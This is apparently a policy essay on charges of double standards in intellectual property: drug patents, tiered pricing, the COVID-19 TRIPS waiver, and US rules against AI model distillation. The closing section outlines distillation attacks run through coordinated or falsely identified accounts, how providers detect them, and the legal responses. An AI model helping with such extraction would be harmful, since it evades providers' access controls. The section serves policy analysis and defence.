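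The sceptic is right about the export mechanism and that the declaration could not protect a country from punishment outside the WTO. But twenty years without a WTO case against a health exception is a real change from 2001, when the United States was suing Brazil. The declaration probably deserves some of the credit, because it made such a case harder to win and more embarrassing to bring. It helped most where a government was already willing to act and already had lawyers and a supplier.

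There is little evidence that the Doha Declaration made anyone believe in TRIPS. India faced sanctions if it refused to grant drug patents, so its compliance is weak evidence of what it thought of the treaty. The poorest countries did not have to comply with the treaty's rules on medicines. No one seems to have measured whether Indian or Thai officials viewed the rules more favorably after 2001.

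Of the four channels through which a complaint of double standards can act, the evidence is strongest for the text of the rule. Governments obtained a written interpretation of TRIPS, and a WTO panel later gave it legal weight. There is also fair evidence that complaints act through the enforcer's own public and firms, since companies and American officials repeatedly retreated after bad publicity. This second channel is unreliable because it depends on public attention, and fewer people were watching Thailand in 2007 than South Africa in 2001.

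Third countries gave the accused governments limited help. The European Parliament defended Thailand while the European Commission questioned its licences, and neither stopped the American penalty. There is little sign that resentment made the accused governments defy the treaty. Thailand, for example, answered its critics by publishing a long legal defence of its licences.

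## Tiered prices and licences for medicines

Drug companies have tried to avoid compulsory licences by making cheaper drugs available themselves. They use tiered pricing, which means selling their own drugs for less in poorer countries, and voluntary licences, which let generic makers sell copies in countries named in the contract. Millions of people now take HIV drugs supplied through these deals, but countries that narrowly miss out on the lower prices, such as Brazil, complain that the deals are unfair.

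### Why a company may gain by charging the poor less

Suppose a company has already paid for the research on a drug, and each course costs $100 to make. One million patients in rich countries would each pay up to $10,000 for a course, and ten million in poor countries would each pay up to $300.

| Price | Patients treated | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 for everyone | 1 million | $9.9 billion |
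| $300 for everyone | 11 million | $2.2 billion |
| $10,000 in rich countries, $300 in poor ones | 11 million | $11.9 billion |

If the company can charge only one price, it will charge $10,000 and sell nothing to the poor. With two prices, it earns $2 billion more and supplies everybody. Rich patients pay no more than they would under a single price, so they are not subsidising the poor.

The arrangement works only if the cheap version stays out of rich countries. The company loses $9,700 in revenue for each patient there who gets it, so the extra $2 billion is gone once about 206,000 of those patients, or 21 per cent, do. The company also loses that $2 billion if health ministries in rich countries cite the $300 price to bargain their own down to $8,000.

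A company can tolerate even less leakage under a licence. If generic makers sell the drug to ten million poor patients for $150 each and pay a 5 per cent royalty, the company earns only $75 million. It would lose all of that if the generic reached even 1 per cent of its rich customers. This is probably one reason licences so strictly limit where generic makers may sell.

Rich countries can keep cheap drugs out by banning parallel imports, and companies can make the cheap and expensive versions look different. *A win-win solution?* (Moon, Jambert and colleagues, 2011) reports that GlaxoSmithKline sold a pneumonia vaccine in two-dose vials to the poorest countries and in one-dose vials to Latin America. A company can also limit a discount to one disease. Gilead, an American company, charged poor countries $18 a vial for an antifungal drug when they used it against a parasitic disease, while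 the price in Britain's private market was $153.

Contracts with confidential rebates are another safeguard, which *Innovative Approaches to Increase Access to Medicines in Developing Countries* describes as a way to prevent re-export. The buyer pays a high official price and later gets some of the money back. Traders therefore can't buy the medicine at a low price to resell, and ministries in other countries have no low price to cite. Unfortunately, the confidentiality also hides the real price from other poor countries.

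For HIV drugs, leakage seems to have been manageable. WHO's *Accelerating Access Initiative* (2002) reports that a UNAIDS pilot begun in 1998 showed that companies could limit it. Tiered prices would be harder to maintain within Europe, where goods move freely and governments base their prices on one another's. *Barriers for Access to New Medicines* reports that the European industry federation considered lower prices for Europe's poorer countries but did not pursue the idea.

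### The Accelerating Access Initiative

In May 2000, five drug companies and five international bodies, including WHO and the World Bank, launched the Accelerating Access Initiative to make HIV drugs cheaper in developing countries. An interested government contacted UNAIDS, and UN staff helped it write a treatment plan. The government then negotiated with each company separately, usually for a one-year supply agreement. By June 2002, 80 countries had expressed interest and 19 had agreements. In the least developed countries, some prices had fallen to between 10 and 20 per cent of what rich countries paid.

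About 27,000 people in those 19 countries were getting treatment by the end of 2001, nearly ten times as many as before. But some 6 million people in developing countries needed it, and WHO itself called the number of beneficiaries "disappointingly low". In many of the poorest countries, a year's supply of drugs still cost more than the average person produced in a year. Clinics also lacked staff and HIV tests.

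The activist group Act Up-Paris (2002) accused the companies of using the initiative to protect their monopolies and discriminating between countries. The second charge had some basis. *Medicines and vaccines for the world's poorest* gives average prices in Latin America and the Caribbean for a year of one three-drug treatment. In May 2001 the treatment cost $12,569 in Haiti and $3,914 in Mexico, a far richer country. A year later the price in Haiti had fallen to $1,484, but Mexico's had hardly changed and El Salvador's was still $5,583.

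It is hard to say how much the initiative lowered prices, because generic competition arrived at the same time. The table combines prices from WHO, *HIV Treatment as Prevention* and *Does the political will exist to bring quality-assured and affordable drugs* with Cipla's offer of February 2001. The treatments differ because doctors later switched to better drugs.

| Date | Seller | Price of a year's first-line treatment |
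|---|---|---|
| June 2000 | Original companies | $10,439 |
| February 2001 | Cipla, offer to MSF | $350 |
| September 2001 | Original companies | $727 |
| By June 2002 | Cheapest generic in an initiative country | $295 |
| After 2015 | Generic makers | $64–102 |

The original companies cut their price by 93 per cent in fifteen months and were still charging twice as much as Cipla.

### Tiered prices against generic competition

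Generics stayed cheaper over the following years. Moon and colleagues cite a review of more than 7,000 purchases by developing countries between 2002 and 2007, which found that the original company's tiered price was 23 to 498 per cent higher than the generic price for 15 of 18 HIV drugs. Some of these researchers worked for MSF, which campaigns for generics, but the prices come from records of what buyers paid. The comparison favours generic makers in one respect, because they had not paid for the research.

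Tiered prices also tended not to fall until a competitor entered the market. In 2002 Abbott set the price of Kaletra, the HIV drug that Thailand later licensed, at $500 a year for Africa and the least developed countries, and kept it there for seven years. In August 2009 a generic became available at $470, and within weeks Abbott cut its price to $440.

Countries outside Abbott's lowest tier had to bargain one by one. In 2006 Honduras paid $7,775, about six times as much as Brazil, although its income per person was a quarter of Brazil's. Brazil was a bigger customer and could credibly threaten a compulsory licence. That year, under pressure from campaigners, Abbott offered a price of $2,200 to 40 countries it had left out. After Thailand issued its licence in January 2007, Abbott cut this price to $1,000, so the licence also helped countries that had taken no risk themselves.

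Tiered pricing worked better in small markets. Eli Lilly sold two drugs for drug-resistant tuberculosis to a WHO programme for less than any generic maker charged. The programme approved fewer than 50,000 treatments between 2000 and 2008, so competitors had little reason to build factories. After Lilly stopped making one of the drugs, its price rose from 14 to 59 cents a capsule. Moon and colleagues conclude that competition should be the norm, with tiered pricing as a stopgap where there are too few patients or manufacturers.

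### The Medicines Patent Pool

Voluntary licences can create that competition without a fight over patents. The Medicines Patent Pool, founded in 2010, negotiates a licence with the patent owner for a list of countries, then sublicenses it to several generic makers, mostly Indian, which compete on price. Pooling these licences also makes it easier to combine different companies' drugs in one pill.

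The pool sometimes gets licences for more countries than the company had offered by itself. The HIV drug company ViiV had licensed generic makers for 67 countries. The pool raised this to 92 and also got permission for sales where no patent blocked them, which brought the total to 131, according to *Projected savings through public health voluntary licences of HIV drugs* (Juneja, Gupta and colleagues, 2017).

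Juneja and colleagues, some of whom worked for the pool, estimated that its HIV licences would save $2.3 billion between 2010 and 2028, or $43 for every dollar the pool spent. They counted patients in countries where a licence had removed a patent barrier, and multiplied by the gap between the company's tiered price and the generic price. Most of these savings were forecasts. They also assumed that just as many people would have been treated at the higher prices, so the estimate counts money saved and leaves out any lives saved. *From Innovation to Access*, the Medicines Patent Pool's annual report for 2025, puts the savings so far at $2.6 billion, from licences that now cover other diseases as well as HIV. The pool says its licensees have supplied 148 countries.

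Outside researchers have also found benefits, though they disagree about the size. *TRIPS to Where?* reviews two studies, one of which found that adding an HIV drug to the pool raised the generic share of purchases by about 7 per cent, and the other by about 20 per cent. Galasso and Schankerman (2024), in *Licensing life-saving drugs for developing countries*, found that licensing rose sharply as soon as a patent entered the pool, but that sales rose much less. They attribute this to each licence bundling countries together. A generic maker that wants to sell in Nigeria, for example, may also get permission for dozens of small countries where it never sells.

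### Gilead's licences for hepatitis C and HIV

Gilead's drug sofosbuvir cures most people with hepatitis C, a virus that damages the liver. A 12-week course cost $84,000 in the United States, $54,000 in Britain, $25,000 in Spain and $900 in Egypt, according to *Price and affordability of direct-acting antiviral regimens for hepatitis C virus*. In 2014 Gilead licensed Indian companies to sell generics in 91 countries. By 2017 one of these generics cost as little as $260 a course, according to *Public health round-up*.

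The licences seem to have got more people treated. One study in *TRIPS to Where?* found that within two years, voluntary licences led to treatment for an extra 54 of every 1,000 people diagnosed. But in Egypt, which had no patent on sofosbuvir, generic competition eventually brought the price of a course below $90, a tenth of what Gilead had charged even after a 99 per cent discount.

Gilead's licence left out China, Brazil and Thailand, which companies saw as potentially profitable markets, according to *Aiming at the Global Elimination of Viral Hepatitis*. Brazil negotiated a price of about $7,000. *Compulsory Licenses for Cancer Drugs* puts the number of infected people outside the licence at 73 million. That figure must come from an older, higher estimate of the epidemic, because WHO later counted only 71 million infections worldwide.

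Gilead moved faster with lenacapavir, a twice-yearly injection that prevents HIV almost completely. In October 2024, before any regulator had approved it for prevention, Gilead (2024) gave six generic makers in India, Egypt and Pakistan royalty-free licences to supply 120 countries. It also planned to sell its own version there at no profit until the generic makers could meet demand. UNAIDS (2024) applauded Gilead for not waiting for approval.

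American regulators approved the first generic injectable lenacapavir 16 months after Gilead's original, according to Unitaid's *U.S. FDA approves first generic injectable lenacapavir for HIV prevention* (2026), and it reached Zambia in November 2026. Its maker has promised a price of $40 a year, whereas Gilead's American list price at launch was about $28,000. Delays may still occur because people need tablets when they start the injections, and Make Medicines Affordable's *Lenacapavir* (2026) warns that these are lacking.

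Gilead earns nothing from a generic injection in Zambia, so the profit calculation above cannot explain this licence. Gilead may be protecting its reputation or trying to discourage governments from issuing compulsory licences. *Profits First, Health Second* attributes the industry's use of tiered pricing to both motives. If that is right, Zambia's low price is partly a result of the campaigns of 2001 and Thailand's compulsory licences.

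Gilead again left out much of Latin America. Make Medicines Affordable's *A pathway is not access* (2026) names 14 excluded countries, including Argentina, Brazil, Mexico and Peru. Brazil's exclusion caused particular resentment because Brazilians had taken part in the trials, a complaint MSF made in allAfrica's *Gilead, Governments Must Make HIV Prevention Medicine More Accessible* (2026). In September 2026 Gilead agreed to supply the region through the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO), which buys medicines for its member governments. Campaigners demanded transparency about the agreement. In July Merck had licensed an HIV-prevention pill, still in trials, for 129 countries. ITPC's *Alimatravir Should Cost $3 a Year* (2026) objects that the licence excluded many of the same countries.

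### Why middle-income countries complain most

A middle-income country often has enough wealthy patients to make a high price profitable. Suppose a country has a million patients, of whom a tenth can pay $3,000 for the $100 drug and the rest can pay $300. The company earns $290 million if it charges $3,000 and $200 million if it charges $300. It will choose the higher price, and 900,000 people will go without the drug. Charging two prices would solve this, but it is harder to keep prices separate within a country than between countries. Moon and colleagues note that Brazil and South Africa are among the world's most unequal countries, so the average incomes that companies use to sort countries are a poor guide to what most patients there can afford.

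Middle-income countries also get less aid. Most people with hepatitis C live in these countries, but donors are reluctant to pay for their treatment and have been cutting HIV funding there, according to *Treatment advocate tactics to expand access to antiviral therapy*. A health ministry in such a country may face higher medicine prices while its foreign aid is falling.

Middle-income countries such as Brazil and Thailand can also make their complaints heard more easily than poorer countries, which may not find out when they are paying too much.

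The companies can reasonably reply that Brazil is much richer than Zambia and should contribute something to research, and few people would dispute that. But nobody has agreed how much more than Zambia it should pay, and in practice the amount depends on how well Brazil bargains.

### The American complaint about free-riding

Since 2025 the United States has made the opposite complaint, that other rich countries pay too little. According to the Trump administration, European governments force prices down and leave Americans to pay for research that benefits everyone. Its remedy is "most-favoured-nation" pricing, which ties American prices to those abroad. Twenty-six companies had agreed by 31 August 2026 to charge Medicaid, the public insurance programme for poorer Americans, what other countries, mainly in Europe, pay. Semuels (2026) reports in *What Trump's Most-Favored-Nation Deal Means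 for Drug Prices* that experts doubted the deals would do as much as the administration claimed.

Americans do pay more than Europeans for medicines, as sofosbuvir showed, partly because their own government chose for decades not to bargain as European governments do. European governments break no rule by paying less, since a patent does not oblige anybody to pay what its owner asks. The charge of a double standard fits better when European officials defend patents abroad, as the European trade commissioner did against Thailand, while their governments refuse to pay high prices at home.

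Tying prices together can also hurt the countries that pay less. Suppose that half of the million rich patients in the first example are Americans paying $14,000, and half are Europeans paying $6,000. The company earns $9.9 billion. If all the Americans got the European price, it would earn $5.9 billion. It could earn $6.95 billion by leaving Europe and keeping the American price at $14,000, and more still by getting Europe to pay more. If only a fifth of the Americans got the lower price, as might happen with a rule limited to Medicaid, the company would lose $0.8 billion. That is less than the $2.95 billion it earns in Europe, so it would have good reason to stay there.

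Euronews warned in *US push to cut drug prices could mean longer waits* (2026) that European patients could face delays. European governments have considered negotiating drug prices together, according to *MFN sparks defiance from Europe's larger nations, uncertainty among smaller ones* (Fattorini, 2026). In January 2026 President Trump claimed to have pressured President Macron into raising a drug's price in France, but the French presidency called this "fake news", according to *Trump's Davos drug pricing claims decried as 'fake news' by French presidency* (Kansteiner, 2026).

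Latin America had a similar experience on a smaller scale. The Pan American Health Organization (PAHO) has long required vaccine suppliers, by contract, to give it their lowest price anywhere. Around 2010 GlaxoSmithKline offered its pneumonia vaccine to the poorest countries for $7 a dose, falling to $3.50, but would not give PAHO the same price. PAHO at first refused to buy the vaccine but later accepted a price of $14.85 a dose.

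### When tiers settle a dispute and when they start one

Tiers seem to quieten a dispute when they give the lowest price to the countries with the strongest grievance. Objections to Gilead's lenacapavir licences have mostly been about the countries left out, and even the International AIDS Society (IAS, 2024), which said the licences excluded millions of people, began by applauding them. Officials in Zambia may have no reason to complain while the drug costs $40, even if they think no better of drug patents than before.

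Less conflict over access to medicines does not necessarily mean that access is fairer. The poorest countries gave the Doha coalition much of its moral force, and in 2001 American negotiators made an offer that failed to separate them from Brazil and India. A generous licence for 120 countries might separate them, because the countries it covers no longer need Brazil's help to get the drug. In *Could international compulsory licensing reconcile tiered pricing of pharmaceuticals*, Ooms, Forman and colleagues (2014) describe a related fear among campaigners that an international system of tiered prices would leave less room for compulsory licences and generics.

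Tiers tend to cause disputes when the company sets the boundary alone and it looks arbitrary. Bristol-Myers Squibb charged southern Africa, which had the world's highest HIV rates, $547 a year for a drug it sold to other poor countries for $412. It would help to publish the criteria and to raise prices gradually with income, so that a slightly richer country does not pay ten times as much as its neighbour.

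Whether an excluded country has an alternative probably matters even more. Thailand could turn to Indian generics, and Abbott cut its price. A country in a low tier for AI chips would have no such option unless someone else made comparable chips and was willing to sell them.

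## The COVID-19 waiver dispute and the limits of patent exceptions

Thailand could turn to Indian generics because a competent chemist can copy a pill. But in the COVID-19 pandemic countries wanted vaccines, and few companies knew how to make the best ones. Poorer countries complained again that rich ones were defending patents abroad while looking after themselves. In June 2022 they won another text at the WTO, but it was much narrower than the one they had asked for and did little to get vaccines made.

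### From a broad waiver to a narrow decision

On 2 October 2020, before any vaccine was on the market, India and South Africa's *Waiver from Certain Provisions of the TRIPS Agreement* (2020) asked WTO members to suspend protection for patents, copyright, industrial designs and undisclosed information, the treaty's term for trade secrets. The suspension would have applied to anything used to prevent, contain or treat COVID-19, including masks and ventilators as well as drugs. The waiver would have let a government stop enforcing all these rights at once, without risking a WTO case or paying the fee that a compulsory licence requires.

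The two governments argued that the existing flexibilities were too slow for a pandemic, especially the Article 31bis procedure for importing drugs made under licence. When the TRIPS Council debated the proposal two weeks later, most of the support came from developing and least developed countries, according to Knowledge Ecology International's *WTO TRIPS Council (October 2020)*. KnowledgeGov, a blog sympathetic to the proposal, counted 65 eventual co-sponsors and more than 100 supporters. Its opponents, mostly rich countries, argued that the waiver was unnecessary, might disrupt supply chains and discourage research, and left it unclear what would happen to trade secrets, according to Mercurio and Upreti's *From Necessity to Flexibility* (2022).

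The United States changed sides on 5 May 2021. Devex's *US backs waiver for intellectual property rights for COVID-19 vaccines* attributes the change to pressure at home and abroad, which grew during a disastrous outbreak in India. But USTR's *Statement from Ambassador Katherine Tai on the Covid-19 Trips Waiver* (2021) supported a waiver for vaccines only. It also promised more help with production and distribution "as our vaccine supply for the American people is secured". The United States could be more generous than in October 2020 because its own supply was more secure.

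China also came to support the waiver, but Germany still opposed it. In June the EU proposed an alternative of fewer export restrictions, more production at affordable prices, and easier use of compulsory licences (EEAS, *EU proposes a strong multilateral trade response to the COVID-19 pandemic*). The United States, the EU, India and South Africa then negotiated a compromise. None of the four was willing to introduce it at the TRIPS Council, so the WTO's director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, did so in May 2022. After more bargaining, ministers adopted the WTO's *Ministerial Decision on the TRIPS Agreement* (2022) on 17 June.

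| | India and South Africa, October 2020 | United States, May 2021 | WTO decision, June 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rights affected | Patents, copyright, designs, trade secrets | "Intellectual property protections" | Patents |
| Products | Anything for preventing, containing or treating COVID-19 | Vaccines | Vaccines |
| Who could use it | All members | Not stated | Developing countries |
| How long | Until most of the world was immune | Not stated | Five years, to June 2027 |

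The decision's main effect was to let a developing country export any share of the vaccines it made under a compulsory licence to other developing countries. SIPLA's *Position Statement of 5 July 2022* (2022), from a research group at Germany's Max Planck Institute, found that the decision otherwise did not substantively change the law. For example, the decision let a government skip negotiations with the patent owner, but TRIPS already allowed that in an emergency.

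The decision also encouraged developing countries that could already make COVID-19 vaccines to promise not to use its provisions. These countries were the best placed to help, and Mercurio and Upreti struggle to see how asking them to opt out would bring relief from the pandemic.

Ministers gave themselves six months to decide whether the waiver should also cover tests and treatments. The TRIPS Council gave up on reaching a decision in February 2024, according to Knowledge Ecology International's *WTO charts a course for addressing the role of IP*. By early 2026, the South Centre's *Analysis of Intellectual Property Issues Ahead of the WTO 14th Ministerial Conference* described some members as routinely reluctant to discuss intellectual property.

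### What rich countries did for themselves

Before any vaccine had reached the market, developed countries with 13 per cent of the world's population had ordered 51 per cent of the doses, according to Oxfam figures cited by Mercurio and Upreti. Even if everyone else had bought all the remaining doses, developed countries would have had about seven times as many per person. Some of this early buying was prudent, because nobody knew which candidates would work, and large orders gave companies a reason to build factories. But it also put other buyers further back in the queue.

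The gap was still wide in 2022. WHO's African Region, which contains most of the world's low-income countries, had received 632 million doses, or 56 for every 100 people. This was 40 per cent of what it needed to fully vaccinate 70 per cent of its population. By July of that year, health workers around the world had given 12 billion doses, or roughly 150 for every 100 people.

Strzyżyńska's *WTO fails to reach agreement on providing global access to Covid treatments* reports that researchers estimated equal access to vaccines could have prevented more than half of COVID-19 deaths in low- and middle-income countries. Such an estimate depends on how quickly clinics could have used the extra doses, and it does not show that patents prevented these countries from getting them.

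The EU could say it had shared more vaccines than most. Its *Urgent Trade Policy Responses to the COVID-19 Crisis* (2021) reports that it had exported about half of the doses it produced, more than 250 million by June 2021. That total does not show how many went to poor countries.

Some rich countries also prepared to override patents at home. Canada, Germany and Israel passed emergency laws that made compulsory licences possible, as did Chile, Ecuador and Indonesia. Germany's opposition to the waiver therefore looked hypocritical, but the charge is only partly fair, because TRIPS allows every member to issue compulsory licences and the EU was proposing to make it easier for other countries to do so.

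The EU later created a compulsory licence for crises, valid in all its member states, through *Regulation (EU) 2025/2645*, which became law on 16 December 2025 and took effect on 19 January 2026. Once the EU has formally declared an emergency, the European Commission can license a patent if the EU needs the product and cannot get it in reasonable time by other means, such as a voluntary agreement. The patent owner receives a fee, which takes account of any public money that helped to develop the invention, and the licence ends when the emergency does.

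Under the EU's new licensing procedure for its own emergencies, licensed products must stay inside the EU, and customs officers must stop any that appear to be leaving. TRIPS would have allowed some exports. A manufacturer that wants to supply a poor country must apply under an older EU regulation based on the Article 31bis system, although it can now get one licence for production across several member states. Countries without factories therefore still depend largely on the Article 31bis system, which has supplied only Rwanda.

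### Why permission to copy was not enough

mRNA vaccines, such as those from Pfizer and Moderna, consist of genetic instructions wrapped in tiny droplets of fat. A patent may disclose the instructions and the fats, but it is less likely to explain how to mix them at the scale of millions of doses, keep the droplets uniform, or spot a bad batch. Garrison (2024) points out in *The European Parliament has now explicitly acknowledged the know-how problem too* that companies often work out such things after applying for their patents. They can then keep this know-how as a trade secret.

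TRIPS allows a government to license a patent, but it has no equivalent tool for making a company disclose a trade secret. It requires members to protect such secrets. The original waiver would have suspended that duty, so a South African factory that had obtained Pfizer's production manual might have escaped a lawsuit at home. But the waiver would not have obliged Pfizer to hand over the manual or send engineers to explain it.

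Garrison, writing for the group Medicines Law & Policy, argues that a government could use its own law to compel disclosure of know-how without breaching TRIPS. Enforcing such an order against a foreign company is harder. Kenya can override a Kenyan patent, but its order to disclose know-how may have no effect if the people and files that hold it are in Massachusetts. Garrison notes that a Chilean or Indonesian company with few European ties might ignore even an EU order.

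Garrison therefore proposed that every country joining a planned pandemic treaty promise to make companies on its territory share know-how when a pandemic made it necessary. The adopted treaty leaves such transfers to mutual agreement.

The EU came close to giving itself the power to compel disclosure of trade secrets. In March 2024 the European Parliament voted to let the Commission make owners disclose them to a licensee where strictly necessary, with compensation for the owner and fines for refusal. A year later, Preiss (2025) reported in *Dispute over trade secrets clouds EU crisis licensing talks* that the issue had deadlocked negotiations and that no member states supported the Commission's proposed new wording. The final law states that it does not oblige anyone to disclose trade secrets.

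This may leave the EU with a licence that works for pills but not for vaccines. It is not a double standard, because European governments denied themselves the same power that poorer countries lacked. They are therefore much harder to accuse of hypocrisy over know-how than over patents.

### The industry's explanation

Drug companies said that shortages of factories and raw materials, not patents, were holding up supply. American officials accepted part of this argument. In her statement, Tai promised to increase the supply of raw materials, and PBS's *U.S. approves waiving intellectual property rules on COVID-19 vaccines* reports that officials did not expect the waiver to affect supply immediately.

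Vaccine production grew very fast without a waiver. In Bio.News' *WTO Ministerial ends, no expansion of COVID IP waiver*, the industry association BIO says that companies made more than 11 billion doses in 2021, and the article adds that nobody used or needed the 2022 decision. Mercurio and Upreti cite research that counted more than 300 manufacturing partnerships. By mid-2022, many developing countries were throwing away expired vaccines, and new factories were short of orders.

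In October 2020, Moderna promised not to enforce its COVID-19 patents during the pandemic. This was a rough test of whether the threat of a patent lawsuit was all that kept other companies from copying its vaccine. No other company brought a copy to market while doses were scarce, so removing that threat was clearly not enough.

However, most of this evidence also fits the view that companies were withholding know-how. A factory counts as capacity only if its staff have learned the process, so a lack of capacity may result from secrecy. The 300 partnerships suggest other manufacturers could learn when the owner agreed to teach them. Afrigen, a company in Cape Town, used public information to make a laboratory version of Moderna's vaccine by early 2022, but making it in quantity would have taken much longer.

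The industry's production figure also weakens its case. BIO says 11 billion doses were enough to give every adult two shots. If so, a shortage of doses overall cannot explain why Africa was so far behind in 2022. Many of those doses did come late in the year, and some health services struggled to deliver what they had, but the order in which buyers were served probably mattered more than total output.

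Nobody used the 2022 decision, but this is weak evidence about whether the original proposal would have worked. The decision came when vaccines were already in surplus, and it left out trade secrets, tests and treatments. A broad waiver in 2020 might have helped with simpler products, such as drugs and protective equipment, but it would probably have done little for mRNA vaccines in the first year, when doses were scarcest.

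### Samples in exchange for vaccines

Poorer countries have since tried to bargain with virus samples and genetic sequences. A company needs one or the other to design a vaccine against a new virus, and the outbreak may begin in a country that has no vaccine industry. Under the Pandemic Agreement, which WHO members adopted on 20 May 2025, countries would share samples and sequences quickly, and participating manufacturers would provide some of the resulting products. The target is 20 per cent of production during a pandemic, with at least half of that donated.

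Governments left the details to an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS), which they have not finished. In May 2026 they extended the talks by a year. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes rival systems proposed by the African countries and the EU. Both proposals include binding contracts with manufacturers, but they differ over where samples and data should be kept, who may use them, and when a company's obligations begin.

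The contracts are also in dispute. More than 80 countries submitted drafts in December 2025. The annex could include complete standard contracts, or it could set minimum terms and let WHO negotiate with each manufacturer afterwards. Complete contracts would be safer for poorer countries, because a company with the only working vaccine in a pandemic can demand almost any terms.

In September 2026, nearly every regional bloc that spoke at the start of a new round of pandemic talks called for contracts (Cullinan, 2026, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*). A few days earlier, the EU's negotiator, Americo Zampetti, had warned that ideological polarisation could derail the agreement (Cullinan, 2026, *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises ‘Ideological Polarisation’*). *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan,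 2026) describes the round as mostly calm but without consensus, with delegates still discussing which pathogens the PABS system should cover. In November, governments repeated their aim of finishing the PABS annex by May 2027 (WHO, 2026, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*).

James Love, who campaigned for compulsory licences before Doha, doubts that samples give poorer countries much leverage. In *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, Love (2026) argues that a company may be able to get the same virus elsewhere, and that proving which sample or sequence it used may be impractical. Restricting access could also slow the research. Love would instead impose the obligation when a company asks a government to approve or buy its vaccine. This would be easier to enforce, but the most valuable markets are in rich countries, whose governments would have to use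 their bargaining power for other countries' benefit.

### What a complaint can win when the knowledge is secret

Permission to copy HIV drugs mattered a great deal in 2001 because Cipla already knew how to make them and had named a price. In 2020, no company seeking to copy mRNA vaccines was in that position. The complaint about vaccines changed American policy within seven months, but even complete success at the WTO would have removed only the legal obstacles to making them.

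Complaints about double standards are more likely to win a share of a product than the knowledge needed to make it. A vaccine company can hand over doses without training a competitor, and outsiders can count them. Obtaining the knowledge requires either the company's consent or an order from a government with jurisdiction over the company, and an order may produce documents without the engineers' help in using them. The same difficulty would arise with the secret parameters of an AI model, though a copied parameter file needs far less explanation than a vaccine factory.

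The best time to demand that a company share know-how is probably before it has been developed, when a government can make sharing a condition of research funding or a large advance order. In 2020 the governments able to do this were mostly rich ones at the front of the queue, and they had little reason to use their bargaining power for anything but earlier delivery.

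## Rules against distillation: the charge of hypocrisy and what happened to compliance

Vaccine makers could keep their know-how inside their factories, but a company that sells access to an AI model reveals some of its know-how with every answer, because a rival can train another model on the answers. American AI companies forbid this practice, called distillation, and their government has openly backed them since April 2026. Chinese officials reply that American companies distil models too, and critics from many countries add that those companies trained on books they never paid for. The charge of hypocrisy has some merit, but it seems to explain little of what Chinese laboratories do. They distil when it benefits them and slow down when a provider manages to block them.

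### What the rules forbid

The basic rule against distillation is a contract term. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne, reports that OpenAI restricts the use of its models' output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and that Anthropic bars customers from training competing systems without permission. Anthropic also does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. A laboratory in Beijing therefore breaks Anthropic's rules by using Claude for any purpose.

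Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how the company enforces these terms. The company uses software to look for large numbers of similar requests aimed at one valuable skill, and for accounts that act together. It checks identities more strictly for the types of account distillers abuse most, and is trying to make its answers less useful for training without making them worse for ordinary customers. It also shares warning signs with other laboratories. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have exchanged some information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, but Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* reports that uncertainty about antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors, has limited how much they share.

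On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, issued a memorandum accusing foreign entities, mostly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale" distillation. He promised that the government would share information with American companies, help them develop defences, and explore ways to hold the foreign distillers accountable. He set no penalties, and he accepted that distillation can be legitimate. The next day the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about three Chinese laboratories.

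On 8 September three American agencies, including the National Security Agency, followed with a joint advisory that recommended defensive measures. The advisory named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times.

Congress is considering penalties. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would cover what it calls a model extraction attack, which Legisletter's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* explains as querying a closed model to copy it, or to train a competitor, while dodging the owner's access controls. The bill would work as follows:

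1. Within 180 days, the executive branch would identify the foreign entities carrying out such attacks and the businesses supplying them with fraudulent accounts.
2. It would report to Congress 30 days later and publish a list of attackers.
3. A committee led by the Commerce Department would vote on whether to put each attacker on the Entity List, which restricts what American companies may supply to it.
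4. The president could also freeze an attacker's assets, but would not have to.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 43 votes to none (The Lobby, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, 2026), a week after its introduction on 15 April. Progress then slowed. Supporters hoped to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, but on 15 November Hansen was still urging Congress to pass it (*The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, 2026). A second, bipartisan bill would have the government's standards agency write guidance on defending against distillation (Johnson, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, 2026).

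### Where existing law might apply

No American statute specifically forbids distillation. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, agrees with Monash Lens that copyright and patents are poorly suited to addressing it, and notes that the leading laboratories have not claimed that distillation infringes their patents.

Trade secret law comes closer, although it does not usually cover answers that any customer can see. A company could argue that thousands of coordinated accounts let a distiller learn far more than any real customer would. An American appeals court allowed a somewhat similar claim in *Compulife v. Newman*, about the mass copying of life insurance quotes from a public website, but that case involved a proprietary database and allegations of copied code.

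Sokhansanj thinks a claim would be stronger if distillers were getting a model's full hidden reasoning, but in July saw no evidence that they were. Anthropic had already accused Moonshot of trying to reconstruct Claude's reasoning, and in September OpenAI made a similar accusation about its own models, but neither accusation shows that Moonshot succeeded.

The most promising law may be the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law. In 2021 the Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* that people who are allowed to access certain information do not break this law merely by looking at it for a forbidden purpose. A paying customer who distils a model in breach of contract therefore probably does not break it either. A company that returns under a false identity after a provider has banned it faces more legal risk. Sokhansanj compares this situation to *United States v. Cuomo*,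 in which an appeals court upheld the convictions of people who used others' credentials to extract records from a public state website.

This law punishes the deception but not the training itself. A company that distilled a model through a real account in its own name, and stopped when told to, might face only a contract claim. Deception is also easier to prove in an American court than to punish, because most of the accused are in China. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* recommends sanctions instead for this reason.

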